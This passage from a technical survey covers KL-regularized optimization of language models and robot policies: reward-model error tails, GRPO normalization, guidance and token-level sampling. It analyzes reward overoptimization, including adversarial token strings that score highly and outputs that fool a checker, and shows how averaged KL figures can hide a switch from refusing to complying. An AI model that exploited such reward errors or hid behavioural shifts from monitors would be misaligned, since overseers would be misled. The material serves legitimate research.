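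When X and V are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the result is reversed: the true value under the optimal policy grows without bound as the penalty λ falls towards zero. This can fail if X and V are not independent. Suppose V is standard normal, and the reward model is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean but adds Gaussian noise with variance 4 to the scores of the rest. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. Yet the highest scores come from outputs near the mean with large positive errors, so selecting for them leaves the true value within one standard deviation of the mean.

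The problem also arises with methods that don't use KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues get similar results, under slightly stronger assumptions, by keeping only outputs whose measured reward exceeds a rising threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the tail of the error determines whether optimizing the measure becomes useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption of independence and construct a case in which large errors tend to occur where the true value is low. Selecting for the measure then drives the true value to its minimum. In this example, a lighter (though still heavy) tail makes the true value fall faster, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine how bad the outcome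 is.

### Measured tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. A finite set of scores cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, so they treat the scores as heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with more extreme values than a normal distribution would give.

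Random sampling reveals little about one-in-a-billion outputs, so they also searched directly for token strings that Starling scored highly. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the base and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. By the rough rule above, this string would not dominate the policy's outputs until β passed 500. That is reassuring about this string, but similar strings could together have a much higher probability, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possibilities.

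Later evidence also points mostly to light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined nine reward distributions from competition mathematics. All had skewed bodies with several peaks, but the top 20% of scores closely followed a Gaussian curve. Zhang and colleagues say that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

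Light tails do not guarantee that the highest-scoring outputs are good. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, but wrong ones could still dominate the highest scores. Gao and colleagues also found that gold scores fell under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is dependence between error and true value, though they allow that the reward models in Gao and colleagues' study may have had heavier tails.

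Zhang and colleagues made the reward tails heavier by raising rewards to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, which preserves the ranking of outputs but stretches the extremes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards with λ = 1 and used a stronger reward model's score as a stand-in for true quality. Under a KL penalty, that score rose and then collapsed. It was much more stable when they replaced KL with Rényi divergence of order 2 or more, which penalizes large likelihood ratios more heavily. Under the Rényi penalty, the optimal policy weights outputs by a power of the reward above some threshold instead of by an exponential, and at order 2 the weight is linear.

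A similar contrast appeared, with unaltered rewards, in a policy trained to attack a reward model using token sequences that need not make sense as text. KL-regularized training produced a much heavier upper tail, so a reward that is well behaved under the base policy may not stay so under the trained policy.

### Best-of-Tails

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) chooses between exponential and linear weighting separately for each prompt. It works like soft best-of-n, but it estimates the reward's tail from the best of its N candidates before setting the weights.

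Rewards are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the tail describes how the gap 1 − r behaves near zero. The probability of a gap smaller than u is modeled as about u^(1/h), where h is the tail index. A large h means that many outputs are already close to the top score, and a small h means that high-scoring outputs are rare. Hsu and colleagues call a large h a heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues use that term differently. In Hsu and colleagues' setting, rewards are bounded, so a tilted policy always exists.

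To estimate h they use the Hill estimator, a standard tool for extreme values. With the scores sorted from the highest, r₁, downwards, it averages over the top k:

h ≈ (1/k) Σ log((1 − r_(k+1)) / (1 − r_i)), with k about √N.

If the top five of 16 scores are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, then k = 4 and h is about 1.17. If they are 0.30, 0.28, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25, h is about 0.04. The estimate then sets an order α = 1 + h/(h + h₀), where h₀ is the median of h over the prompts, and each candidate gets the weight

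(1 + (α − 1) r/λ)^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exp(r/λ), and at α = 2 it is linear in r. These weights come from penalizing Tsallis divergence, a family that ranges from KL divergence to chi-squared divergence.

The order changes what the coefficient means. At λ = 0.1, exponential weighting favours a score of 1 over a score of 0.5 by a factor of 148. With h₀ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9 for the first prompt above and 5.3 for the second.

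The reasoning behind the rule is that when most outputs score near the top, stronger selection gains little and mainly amplifies the reward model's errors. When high scores are rare, linear weighting does not favor them strongly enough to pick them out. Hsu and colleagues support this by approximating an upper bound on the loss of true reward in the limits of very large and very small h.

The experiments with Best-of-Tails covered school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, using three base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models. They also covered open-ended instructions, using a smaller model. As the number of samples, N, rose to 1,024, best-of-n and exponential weighting typically kept raising the measured reward while accuracy eventually fell. Linear weighting avoided the fall but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached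 higher accuracy than either approach in some pairings, such as Mistral-7B with a 2-billion-parameter reward model on competition mathematics, but only matched the better of the two in others.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the Hill estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples, that their formula for α is a heuristic, and that a reward distribution with several peaks can distort it. Such distributions may be common. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) consistently found two peaks in the scores for individual prompts across three reward models, and its plotted examples come from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that Hsu and colleagues also used.

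## One coefficient across prompts, states and lengths

A language model has a different base distribution for each prompt, and a robot has a different one for each state. The reward distribution therefore changes with the prompt or state, even if the reward function and β stay fixed.

Pass-or-fail rewards show how much this matters. Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the probability that the base policy answers correctly. Tilting multiplies the odds of success by e^β, so the new success rate μ satisfies

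log(μ/(1 − μ)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + β.

Tilting leaves the relative probabilities of any two correct answers as they were, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, and the same holds for any two wrong ones. The divergence therefore depends only on p and μ:

KL = μ log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − p)).

| Base success rate | KL at β = 5 (nats) | KL at β = 10 | KL at β = 20 | Ceiling, log(1/p) |
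|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | 0.0006 | 0.19 | 13.8 | 13.8 |

Of the prompts compared, the policy changes least on the one-in-a-million prompt at β = 5 and most on that prompt at β = 20. Its success rate there is only 0.015% at β = 5, so the policy has hardly changed, but it reaches 99.8% at β = 20. On the even-odds prompt, the success rate is already close to its ceiling at β = 5.

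Differentiating the divergence with respect to p gives the base success rate at which the divergence is largest for a given β. This rate falls from 2.7% at β = 5, where the divergence is 2.4 nats, to about one in 26 million at β = 20, where it is 16 nats. Raising the coefficient therefore shifts the largest departures to prompts that the base policy almost never solves.

The same arithmetic applies to a policy cloned from human drivers. On an empty road, perhaps 99% of the drivers' actions are acceptable, and a tilt of β = 5 towards them moves the policy by 0.01 nats. In an emergency where only 1% of drivers react correctly, the same tilt towards correct reactions moves it by 2.1 nats.

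With graded rewards, the coefficient at which a better but rarer answer becomes more likely than a worse one also varies from prompt to prompt. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which two answers have rewards of 0.75 and 1 and base log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The better answer becomes more likely when β exceeds 1.90/0.25, or 7.6. In their simulation, the preference did switch between β = 6.7 and β = 10. If the better answer's base log-probability had been −14.05, the switch would have come at β = 40.

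*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* recommends specifying the target success rate instead of the coefficient. To reach 90%, β must be 4.4 if the base policy succeeds 10% of the time, 2.2 if it succeeds half the time, and 0 if it already succeeds 90% of the time. The designer has to estimate the base policy's success rate first, for instance from a batch of samples. Using the same target in all three cases fixes the final success rate but does not equalize departure from the base policy, since the divergences are 1.76, 0.37 and 0 nats.

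### Conditioning on a rare outcome

Guidance depends on p too, even at w = 1, the weight that simply conditions the base policy on success. Suppose a checker can tell from the output alone whether it succeeded. Then p(success | y) is 1 for outputs that pass and 0 for the rest, so conditioning removes the failures and divides the probability of each passing output by p. Every output that the new policy can produce has become 1/p times likelier, and

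KL = log(1/p).

The weight is 1 in every case, but the divergence is 0.69 nats for an outcome with an even chance and 13.8 nats for one with a one-in-a-million chance. Changing the weight to another positive value would not change these divergences, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power.

The policy at w = 1 does what the base policy does when the base succeeds, and it has the smallest KL divergence from the base of any policy that always succeeds, so there is some basis for the usual view of it as plain conditional imitation. But when success is rare, even this smallest divergence is large, and the policy depends on a part of the base distribution about which the training data provides very little information. Suppose an expert and a clone of the expert both solve a problem once in a million attempts, and once in 100,000 attempts the clone also produces a defective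 answer that fools the checker. Ordinary sampling would rarely reveal the defect, but after conditioning on a pass, about 91% of the clone's outputs are defective.

If success depends partly on luck, conditioning moves the policy less. The general formula is

KL = log(1/p) + E[log p(success | y)],

where the mean is over the conditioned policy's outputs and is never positive. In the earlier example of people choosing between X and Y, 35% of choices succeed, so log(1/p) is 1.05 nats. Conditioning on success moves the policy by only 0.13 nats, because either choice can succeed or fail.

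### Dividing by the spread within a prompt

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, normalizes rewards separately for each prompt. It samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean has no effect on the tilted policy. Dividing does, because the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is √(p(1 − p)), so the coefficient in effect becomes

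β/√(p(1 − p)).

| Base success rate | KL at β = 1, raw reward (nats) | Effective coefficient after dividing | KL after dividing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 10.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 31.6 | 6.9 |

Among these prompts, the policy moves furthest on the even-odds one under the raw reward, and on the hardest one after normalization. At p = 0.001, normalization raises the divergence from about 0.001 nats to about 6.9. It equalizes the reward's variance across prompts but widens the spread of the divergences.

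Normalization also undermines the main argument for a fixed coefficient, which is that it penalizes departure at the same rate everywhere. After the division, a success on a prompt that the base policy solves 0.1% of the time counts for about 16 times as much as a success on a prompt it solves half the time. The extra weight makes sense if hard problems matter more, but a success on a prompt that the base policy already solves 99.9% of the time gets the same weight.

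The figures in the table describe an idealized target: the policy that exactly maximizes the normalized reward minus the KL penalty, with the normalization held fixed at the base policy's success rate. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the same target for the first iteration of GRPO, apart from a small constant ε added to p(1 − p) to prevent division by zero. The derivation ignores clipping, which limits how much each update can gain from changing an answer's probability. At each later iteration, GRPO recomputes the normalization from the latest policy, while the penalty still refers to the original one. The success rate then follows the recursion

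log(p_n/(1 − p_n)) = log(p_0/(1 − p_0)) + β/√(p_(n−1)(1 − p_(n−1)) + ε).

This can make the departure unstable even on a single prompt. For p_0 = 0.001 and β = 0.2, Mroueh reports that the recursion does not settle. With ε = 0.00001, the success rate goes from 0.1% to 35%, back to 0.15%, up to 14% and down to 0.18%. After the first iteration the policy is 1.8 nats from the base, and after the second it is 0.0001 nats away, with the same coefficient throughout. The cause is that a higher success rate raises the standard deviation, which weakens the next tilt. (Real training takes small gradient steps and would not jump like this, though Mroueh did see oscillating success rates on some questions when training a model with 0.5 billion parameters.)

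The effective coefficient also depends on whether developers apply the KL penalty before or after normalization. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* explains that if they subtract the penalty from the reward before normalizing, the division rescales both together, so the balance between them for a given prompt does not change and β keeps its original meaning. The formula above applies when they add the penalty after normalizing. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) find that with the approximate KL penalty used in practical implementations, the policies that GRPO's updates leave unchanged do not have the exponential form.

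Without a KL penalty, dividing by the standard deviation would not change which policy is best for a single prompt. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO maximizes an increasing function of the success rate p. For large groups, this function is 2 arcsin √p, with slope 1/√(p(1 − p)). The division therefore matters when success on one prompt must be traded off against a penalty or success on other prompts.

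Real groups are small, so training on hard prompts falls well short of the target. If a group's answers are all right or all wrong, there is nothing to compare and no update. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) give the probability of such a unanimous group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability of a correct answer and G is the group size. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, they find that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous. At p = 0.001 the figure is 99.2%, and at p = 0.000001 only about one group in 125,000 would be mixed.

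*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, on extremely hard prompts, even mixed groups severely underestimate the normalized reward of a correct answer. For p = 0.001, the exact value is √(0.999/0.001), or 31.6, but a lone correct answer among eight gets (1 − 1/8)/(√7/8), or 2.65, however hard the prompt is.

Normalization still has visible effects. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), language models learned to predict the probabilities of random outcomes. Models trained with GRPO became extremely overconfident, but they were well calibrated when trained without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

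### Sharpness and difficulty

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, compare ways of scaling rewards by a "sharpness factor", which is the tilt coefficient multiplied by the gap between a good and a bad reward. Their own method, reward budgeting, gives each prompt a total reward of 1 to divide among its correct answers. With groups of eight and λ = 0.001, so that β = 1,000, the factors are as follows. (Dr. GRPO is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.)

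| Correct answers out of 8 | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | Reward budgeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,024 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 250 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 3,024 | 143 |

Adding reward budgeting to six existing training methods raised the average score on five mathematics and physics benchmarks by 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points, across two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The differences in sharpness barely change the exact tilted policy, so that policy cannot explain these gains. A factor of 143 already multiplies the odds of success by e^143, which makes success almost certain under the target. If one answer in eight is correct under the base policy, the target's divergence from it is log 8, or 2.08 nats, at factors of both 1,000 and 3,024. If seven in eight are correct, the divergence is 0.13 nats at all three factors in the last row. Any effect of sharpness must therefore come from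 the path that training takes. Jia and colleagues say that the factor describes an idealized target, not how fast training approaches it, and that they have not isolated the cause of the gains. In a separate experiment with Dr. GRPO, they compared factors of 5,000, 2,000 and 200. Accuracy leveled off sooner with larger factors, but the smallest factor gave the lowest final accuracy.

A different response to uneven difficulty is to remove the prompts at the extremes. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, justify this with a bound, which in the notation used here is

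KL(π0‖π_β) ≥ β² p(1 − p)/2.

The right-hand side is largest at p = 0.5, and they infer that there is most to learn from prompts of middling difficulty. The divergence here averages over the base policy's outputs, so its direction is the opposite of the one used so far. It equals K(β) − βp and has no upper bound. At p = 0.5 and β = 20 it is 9.3 nats, compared with 0.69 nats for the earlier direction.

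The inequality is also only a small-β approximation, since the proof drops the higher-order terms. At p = 0.5 the exact value is log cosh(β/2), which is below the supposed lower bound of β²/8 for every positive β. The gap is small at β = 1 (0.120 against 0.125) and large at β = 5 (1.8 against 3.1). At β = 20 the ranking of prompts is also wrong, because a prompt with p = 0.01 has a divergence of 15.2 nats, compared with 9.3 for the prompt with p = 0.5.

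Bae and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, keeping only prompts that the current policy solved between 30% and 70% of the time. The model averaged 30.1% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 26.3% without filtering. Removing only easy prompts or only hard ones gave 23.8% to 25.9%. Filtering also makes a shared coefficient easier to interpret. As the base success rate rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the ceiling on KL divergence falls only from 1.20 to 0.36 nats, so no choice of β can produce a 13.8-nat departure on one prompt and a negligible one on the next.

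### A coefficient for each preference pair

Developers can also let the coefficient vary. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, normally with the same λ for every pair. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which chooses λ/(1 + ε), λ or λ/(1 − ε) for each pair. The corresponding tilt coefficients are β(1 + ε), β and β(1 − ε).

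For each preference pair, ε-DPO chooses between the current β, a larger one and a smaller one by estimating the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one at each value. If the log-odds rise steadily with β, the pair gets the largest value. If they fall steadily, it gets the smallest, and otherwise β stays the same. Training a separate model for each value would be impractical, so ε-DPO estimates the neighbouring policies from the logits (the raw scores behind each token's probability) that it has already computed for the current and reference models. It moves the current logits a fraction ε away from the reference for a larger β, or towards it for a smaller one. After each update, the mean coefficient across the batch becomes the starting value for the next batch.

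With λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, for example, each pair gets a tilt coefficient β of 10.1, 10 or 9.9, so the coefficients within a batch differ by at most about 2%. The shared starting value can change much more over many steps. If 70% of pairs get the larger coefficient and 30% get the smaller one at every step, λ falls to 0.068 after 100 steps, and β rises to 14.8.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, ε-DPO outperformed most other variants of preference training, as well as a method that adjusts λ for a whole batch. Its rule depends on how well the model separates the two responses, so it isn't designed to make departures from imitation equal across prompts. A 2% range is also too narrow to do so for prompts as different as those in the pass-or-fail table. A later section covers a different approach, which chooses a separate coefficient for each state to meet a KL budget.

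### Length

A policy that writes text or drives a car makes many choices in sequence. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its log-likelihood ratio is a sum over steps. Averaging that sum over the new policy's outputs gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ_t E_π[KL(π(· | y_<t) ‖ π0(· | y_<t))],

where y_<t is everything before step t. Small changes at each step add up. If the base policy chooses between two options with equal probability and the new policy chooses them 60% and 40% of the time, the divergence is 0.02 nats. Over 100 such steps it is 2 nats, and over 1,000 steps it is 20. A report of "a KL of 0.02" therefore means little unless it says whether the figure is per token or per response.

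Whether a fixed β leads to this growth depends on how the reward scales with length. Suppose the favoured option earns 1 point at every step and the other earns nothing. If the total reward is the sum of the points, β = 0.405 produces the 60–40 split at every step, and the divergence is proportional to length. If the reward is their mean, the effective coefficient per step is β divided by the number of steps. With 100 steps, the whole sequence's divergence is 0.0002 nats instead of 2, and it shrinks as sequences get longer.

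A pass-or-fail reward at the end gives a third pattern. Suppose a task succeeds only if every step is right, and the base policy gets each step right 95% of the time, independently. Its success rate is 60% for a task of 10 steps, 0.6% for 100 steps, and about 5 in 10²³ for 1,000. At β = 5, the divergences are 0.49 nats, 1.7 nats and practically zero. The tilt barely changes the policy on the longest task because success remains extremely unlikely even after the tilt increases its probability.

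### Averages over prompts and tokens

Developers commonly monitor the mean KL divergence over a batch, which can be small even when the policy's behavior has changed completely on a few prompts. For example, a base policy might solve 990 of 1,000 prompts 99% of the time and the other ten once in a million attempts. With β = 20, the divergence is 0.01 nats on each easy prompt and 13.8 on each hard one. The mean is 0.15 nats, and the ten hard prompts account for 93% of the total. An observer who started undecided and received 0.15 nats of evidence would be only 54% sure that the policy had changed, but a typical output on any of the hard prompts would make the observer almost certain.

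Conditioning on outcomes gives a more extreme case. Suppose a model learns to predict actions from the outcomes that followed them, and one outcome occurs once in a million episodes. Conditioning on whether that outcome happened moves the policy by an average of 0.000015 nats across all episodes in the data. If a user always asks for the rare outcome, the policy moves by 13.8 nats every time.

Averaging over training runs can mislead in a similar way. Jia and colleagues plotted accuracy against entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's outputs are. The average of 12 runs showed accuracy levelling off neatly as entropy fell, but the entropy curves of the individual methods differed considerably.

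Averaging divergence over the tokens of a response can hide a changed decision. Suppose the base policy refuses a certain request 99.3% of the time, and the new policy always begins by agreeing, then continues exactly as the base policy would after that beginning. The whole divergence, about 5 nats, comes from the opening words. In a 1,000-token reply, the mean is 0.005 nats per token, which a tiny shift at every token could also produce. Doubling the reply's length would halve the mean.

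## When the policy obtained is not the tilted policy

All the divergences calculated so far assume that sampling or training produces exactly the tilted policy, but few practical methods do this. Image generators and robot controllers that use guidance, language models guided one token at a time, and models trained for a limited number of steps usually end up with a different distribution. In those cases, the formula for the tilted policy's KL divergence is still correct for the tilted policy, but it does not give the divergence of the policy in use.

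### Tilting at every noise level

A diffusion model produces an image or a robot action by starting from random noise and removing it gradually. To train one, developers add noise of varying strength to real examples, and the model learns the score at each strength, which is the gradient of the log-density and points towards more probable values. Write p_t(x) for the base distribution after noise of strength t, and p_t(x | c) for the same thing restricted to examples with a label c, such as "success". Guidance mixes the two scores at every step:

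∇log p_t(x) + w [∇log p_t(x | c) − ∇log p_t(x)].

By Bayes' rule, the bracket is the gradient of log p_t(c | x). When no noise is left, the mixture is therefore the score of the tilted distribution, π0(x) · p(c | x)^w. At any earlier step, it is the score of a distribution that was noised first and then tilted. To sample from the tilted distribution, the sampler would need the score of a distribution that was tilted first and then noised, which is different.

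Suppose a robot's base actions follow a standard normal distribution, and an action x succeeds with probability exp(−x²/2). Conditioning on success narrows the variance from 1 to 1/2, and the exact tilt has variance 1/(1 + w). Noise of variance t widens the two distributions to 1 + t and 1/2 + t. The usual deterministic sampler then moves x, as t changes, at a rate of minus half the score:

dx/dt = (x/2) · [(1 − w)/(1 + t) + w/(1/2 + t)].

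The solution is proportional to (1 + t)^((1−w)/2) · (1/2 + t)^(w/2). If we follow it from very wide noise down to t = 0, we get a normal distribution with variance (1/2)^w.

| w | Variance, exact tilt | Variance, guidance | KL, exact tilt (nats) | KL, guidance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.74 | 2.97 |

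The two agree at w = 1, where guidance is ordinary conditional sampling. For larger w, the divergence under exact tilting grows like half the logarithm of w, while the divergence under guidance grows in proportion to w.

Researchers had noted the mismatch informally for some time before Bradley and Nakkiran published a Gaussian example in 2024. The same year, in *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues proved how guidance behaves in two less simple cases. In one, two equally common classes occupy separate intervals on either side of zero. The label is then certain at every point, so the exact tilt towards the right-hand class is the same for every positive w, and its KL divergence from the base is always log 2, or 0.69 nats. But as w grows, guidance pushes almost all samples towards the end of the right-hand interval farthest from the other class. If they all landed in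 the outermost 1% of the right-hand class, the divergence would be at least log 200, or 5.3 nats.

Chidambaram and colleagues also explain why strong guidance spoils images. When w is large, the sampler's path swings past the edge of the data before coming back. Training examples are scarce there, and the researchers construct cases in which arbitrarily small errors in the learned scores stop the path from returning once w is large enough. They suggest using the largest w at which the path does not swing out and back.

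An exact formula for the output of deterministic guidance came in August 2026 from Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*. Apart from a little noise left at the end, it is

q(x) ∝ π0(x) · p(c | x)^w · exp(−w(w − 1) D(x)/2),

where D(x) adds up the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional scores along the path that ends at x, weighted by the rate of noising. When w is above 1, the last factor penalizes outputs whose paths cross regions where the two scores disagree. It disappears at w = 0 and w = 1. It also cancels when D is the same for every output, as it is for two Gaussians with equal variances, and guidance is then exact at any w.

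The error can also go the other way and leave the policy too close to the base. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) model the conditional distribution as several Gaussian peaks and the unconditional one as a single Gaussian, on the grounds that unconditional models are cruder in practice. In one example, the conditional peaks are at −3 and 3 and the unconditional distribution is a standard normal. At w = 10, the exact tilt has peaks at −30 and 30 with variance 1, but their formula for guidance puts the median positive sample at about 27. Guidance magnifies the features that distinguish each peak, but it also draws samples towards one point, the output the model produces when its starting noise is zero. This collapse has a limit in the Gaussian model. Pfrommer and colleagues also found both effects in large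 pretrained image generators, though the collapse occurred only to a limited degree.

Some newer methods vary the weight, so no single number can be read as the setting for how far the policy departs from imitation. Jiang and Ma vary w with the noise level. Galashov, Pokle and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model*, learn weights that depend on both the noise level and the prompt, because a large fixed weight can make images look better while matching the intended distribution worse.

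### Guidance as policy improvement

Frans and colleagues based their method, CFGRL, on interpreting w as an exponent. They multiply the base policy by a function f of each action's advantage, which is how much more future reward the action brings than the base policy's average in the same state. They prove that the new policy earns at least as much reward as the base if f is bounded, never negative, and never falls as the advantage rises. The last condition means that f and the advantage cannot have a negative covariance, so weighting actions by f cannot lower their mean value in any state. A second theorem shows that raising the exponent w never lowers the expected reward.

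The second theorem holds when a single decision determines the reward. Its proof fails for sequences of decisions because it ranks actions by their advantage under the base policy, and that ranking can change once later decisions improve. Suppose the first choice is between a sure reward of 0.6 and going on to a second choice between rewards of 0 and 1. The base policy chooses at random, so going on has an expected reward of 0.5 and the sure reward ranks higher. If f is the exponential of the advantage, the mean reward is 0.55 at w = 0, 0.75 at w = 3 and 0.71 at w = 10. As w grows further, the policy almost always picks the reward of 1 at the second choice but reaches that choice less and less often, so the mean reward approaches 0.6.

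To avoid estimating f separately, CFGRL labels each recorded action 1 if its advantage is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. One network learns to imitate the actions given their labels, which are hidden 10% of the time, so it supplies both scores that guidance needs. A user can then change w without retraining. The comparison method, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), imitates recorded actions weighted by exp(β × advantage). Each β needs its own training run, and a few heavily weighted actions can dominate the updates.

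Frans and colleagues report trying w at 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3, and AWR's tilt coefficient at 1, 3, 10 and 30, then choosing the best setting for each task. CFGRL scored higher than AWR on eight of nine simulated walking, running and reaching tasks from the ExORL benchmark. On nine tasks from another benchmark, OGBench, it scored higher on four, lower on four and the same on one. It reached 100% against AWR's 70% in one maze, and 20% against 50% in another.

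For the ExORL scores, the paper's appendix lists chosen weights of 3, 10 and 30, most of them outside the range given in the main text. CFGRL's two biggest wins on OGBench both used w = 1, which is plain conditioning, so they did not come from extra guidance.

In another comparison across settings, AWR stopped improving at a tilt coefficient β of about 10, while CFGRL kept improving at higher values of w, up to what Frans and colleagues call a divergence point. They treat w and β as proportional, but a w of 10 and a β of 10 are not comparable, because β has units of one over reward and w has no units.

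In a second set of experiments, they guided policies that imitate whichever actions led to a given goal. Increasing w from 1 to 3 raised the average success rate on 17 of 24 tasks and lowered it on three. In one giant maze, the rate rose from 4% to 30%. Performance sometimes fell at higher weights, which they think was probably because the policy had moved too far from the data. The two-choice example above shows that performance can fall even with perfect sampling and perfect value estimates.

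### Why w should not matter with a pass/fail label

With the label used in the first set of experiments, f is 1 for actions with non-negative advantage and 0 for the rest. Raising f to any positive power w leaves it unchanged, so the exact target is always the base policy with the negative-advantage actions removed. If the base policy picks a non-negative-advantage action half the time in some state, the divergence there is 0.69 nats whether w is 1, 3 or 30.

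This is an inference from the paper's definitions. Frans and colleagues do not draw it, but Chidambaram and colleagues make the same argument about guidance in general. It is consistent with the improvement theorem, which allows the reward to stay the same as w rises. But the theorem then cannot explain why performance changed with w, so the change must come from the difference between guidance and exact tilting, or from imperfections in the trained network.

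The two-interval result suggests how this could help. If left turns are good and right turns are bad, stronger guidance produces sharper left turns, which may earn more reward until they become too sharp. A network may also blur the boundary between good and bad actions, giving actions near it a probability of being good that lies between 0 and 1. In that case, w would have some effect even if what the network has learned were tilted exactly. The argument does not carry over to the goal-reaching experiments, because the probability of reaching a goal can lie between 0 and 1, and raising such values to a power does change the target.

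### Guidance one token at a time

Language models use a version of guidance that works on the next token. In the form given in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), the sampler adds w times the difference between the conditional and unconditional log-probabilities to the unconditional ones, then rescales so that the next token's probabilities sum to one. (That study also excludes tokens that the conditional model finds implausible, which moves the result further from a pure tilt.)

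The rescaling at each step causes the trouble. Multiplying the steps together gives

q(y) ∝ π0(y) · p(c | y)^w / [Z_1 · Z_2(y_<2) · … · Z_T(y_<T)],

where each Z_t is the constant used at step t, which depends on the tokens before it. Exact tilting has one constant for all sequences. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, for a closely related method, that the two agree only when the product of the step constants is the same for every possible sequence.

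For example, suppose a model chooses A or B with equal probability as its first token, and its second token determines whether the answer passes. The answer passes 60% of the time after A and 30% of the time after B. The exact tilt towards passing chooses A two-thirds of the time at any positive w. At the first step of token-level guidance, the odds of A over B are 2 to 1 conditional on passing and even otherwise, so the guided odds are 2^w to 1.

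| w | A first, exact tilt | A first, token by token | KL, exact tilt (nats) | KL, token by token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 67% | 99.9% | 0.80 | 1.20 |

Every output passes in both columns, so the extra divergence buys no extra success. It only removes good answers that begin with B.

Papers do not always distinguish the policy obtained from the tilted policy. *Progress by Pieces* (2025), on generating images token by token, describes the output of token-level guidance as a tilt of the whole sequence, but that description leaves out the step constants.

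Work on sharpening a language model's own distribution distinguishes more carefully between the tilted policy and the policy obtained. The aim is to raise each whole response's probability to a power α, which is a tilt with the base log-probability as the reward and β = α − 1. Lowering the sampling temperature to 1/α instead applies the power token by token. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that this gives a different distribution, because it ignores how the power affects later tokens. Suppose the first token is either A, with a probability of 40% and only one continuation, or B, with a probability of 60% and three equally likely continuations. With the same α = 2, the whole-sequence tilt raises A's probability to 57%, while token-level sharpening lowers it to 31%. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, also constructs a two-token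 case in which the two methods favour different first tokens.

A sampler can correct the error if it can estimate what follows each token. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the exact next-token probabilities are the low-temperature ones multiplied by a factor for the quality of the continuations, and that this factor drops out at the final token. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from an easier distribution and reweights the samples at each step. The estimate also has to assume the right policy for the remaining tokens. *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (2026) tilts each token by its expected reward, assuming that the base policy will write the rest, whereas whole-sequence tilting also tilts the rest.

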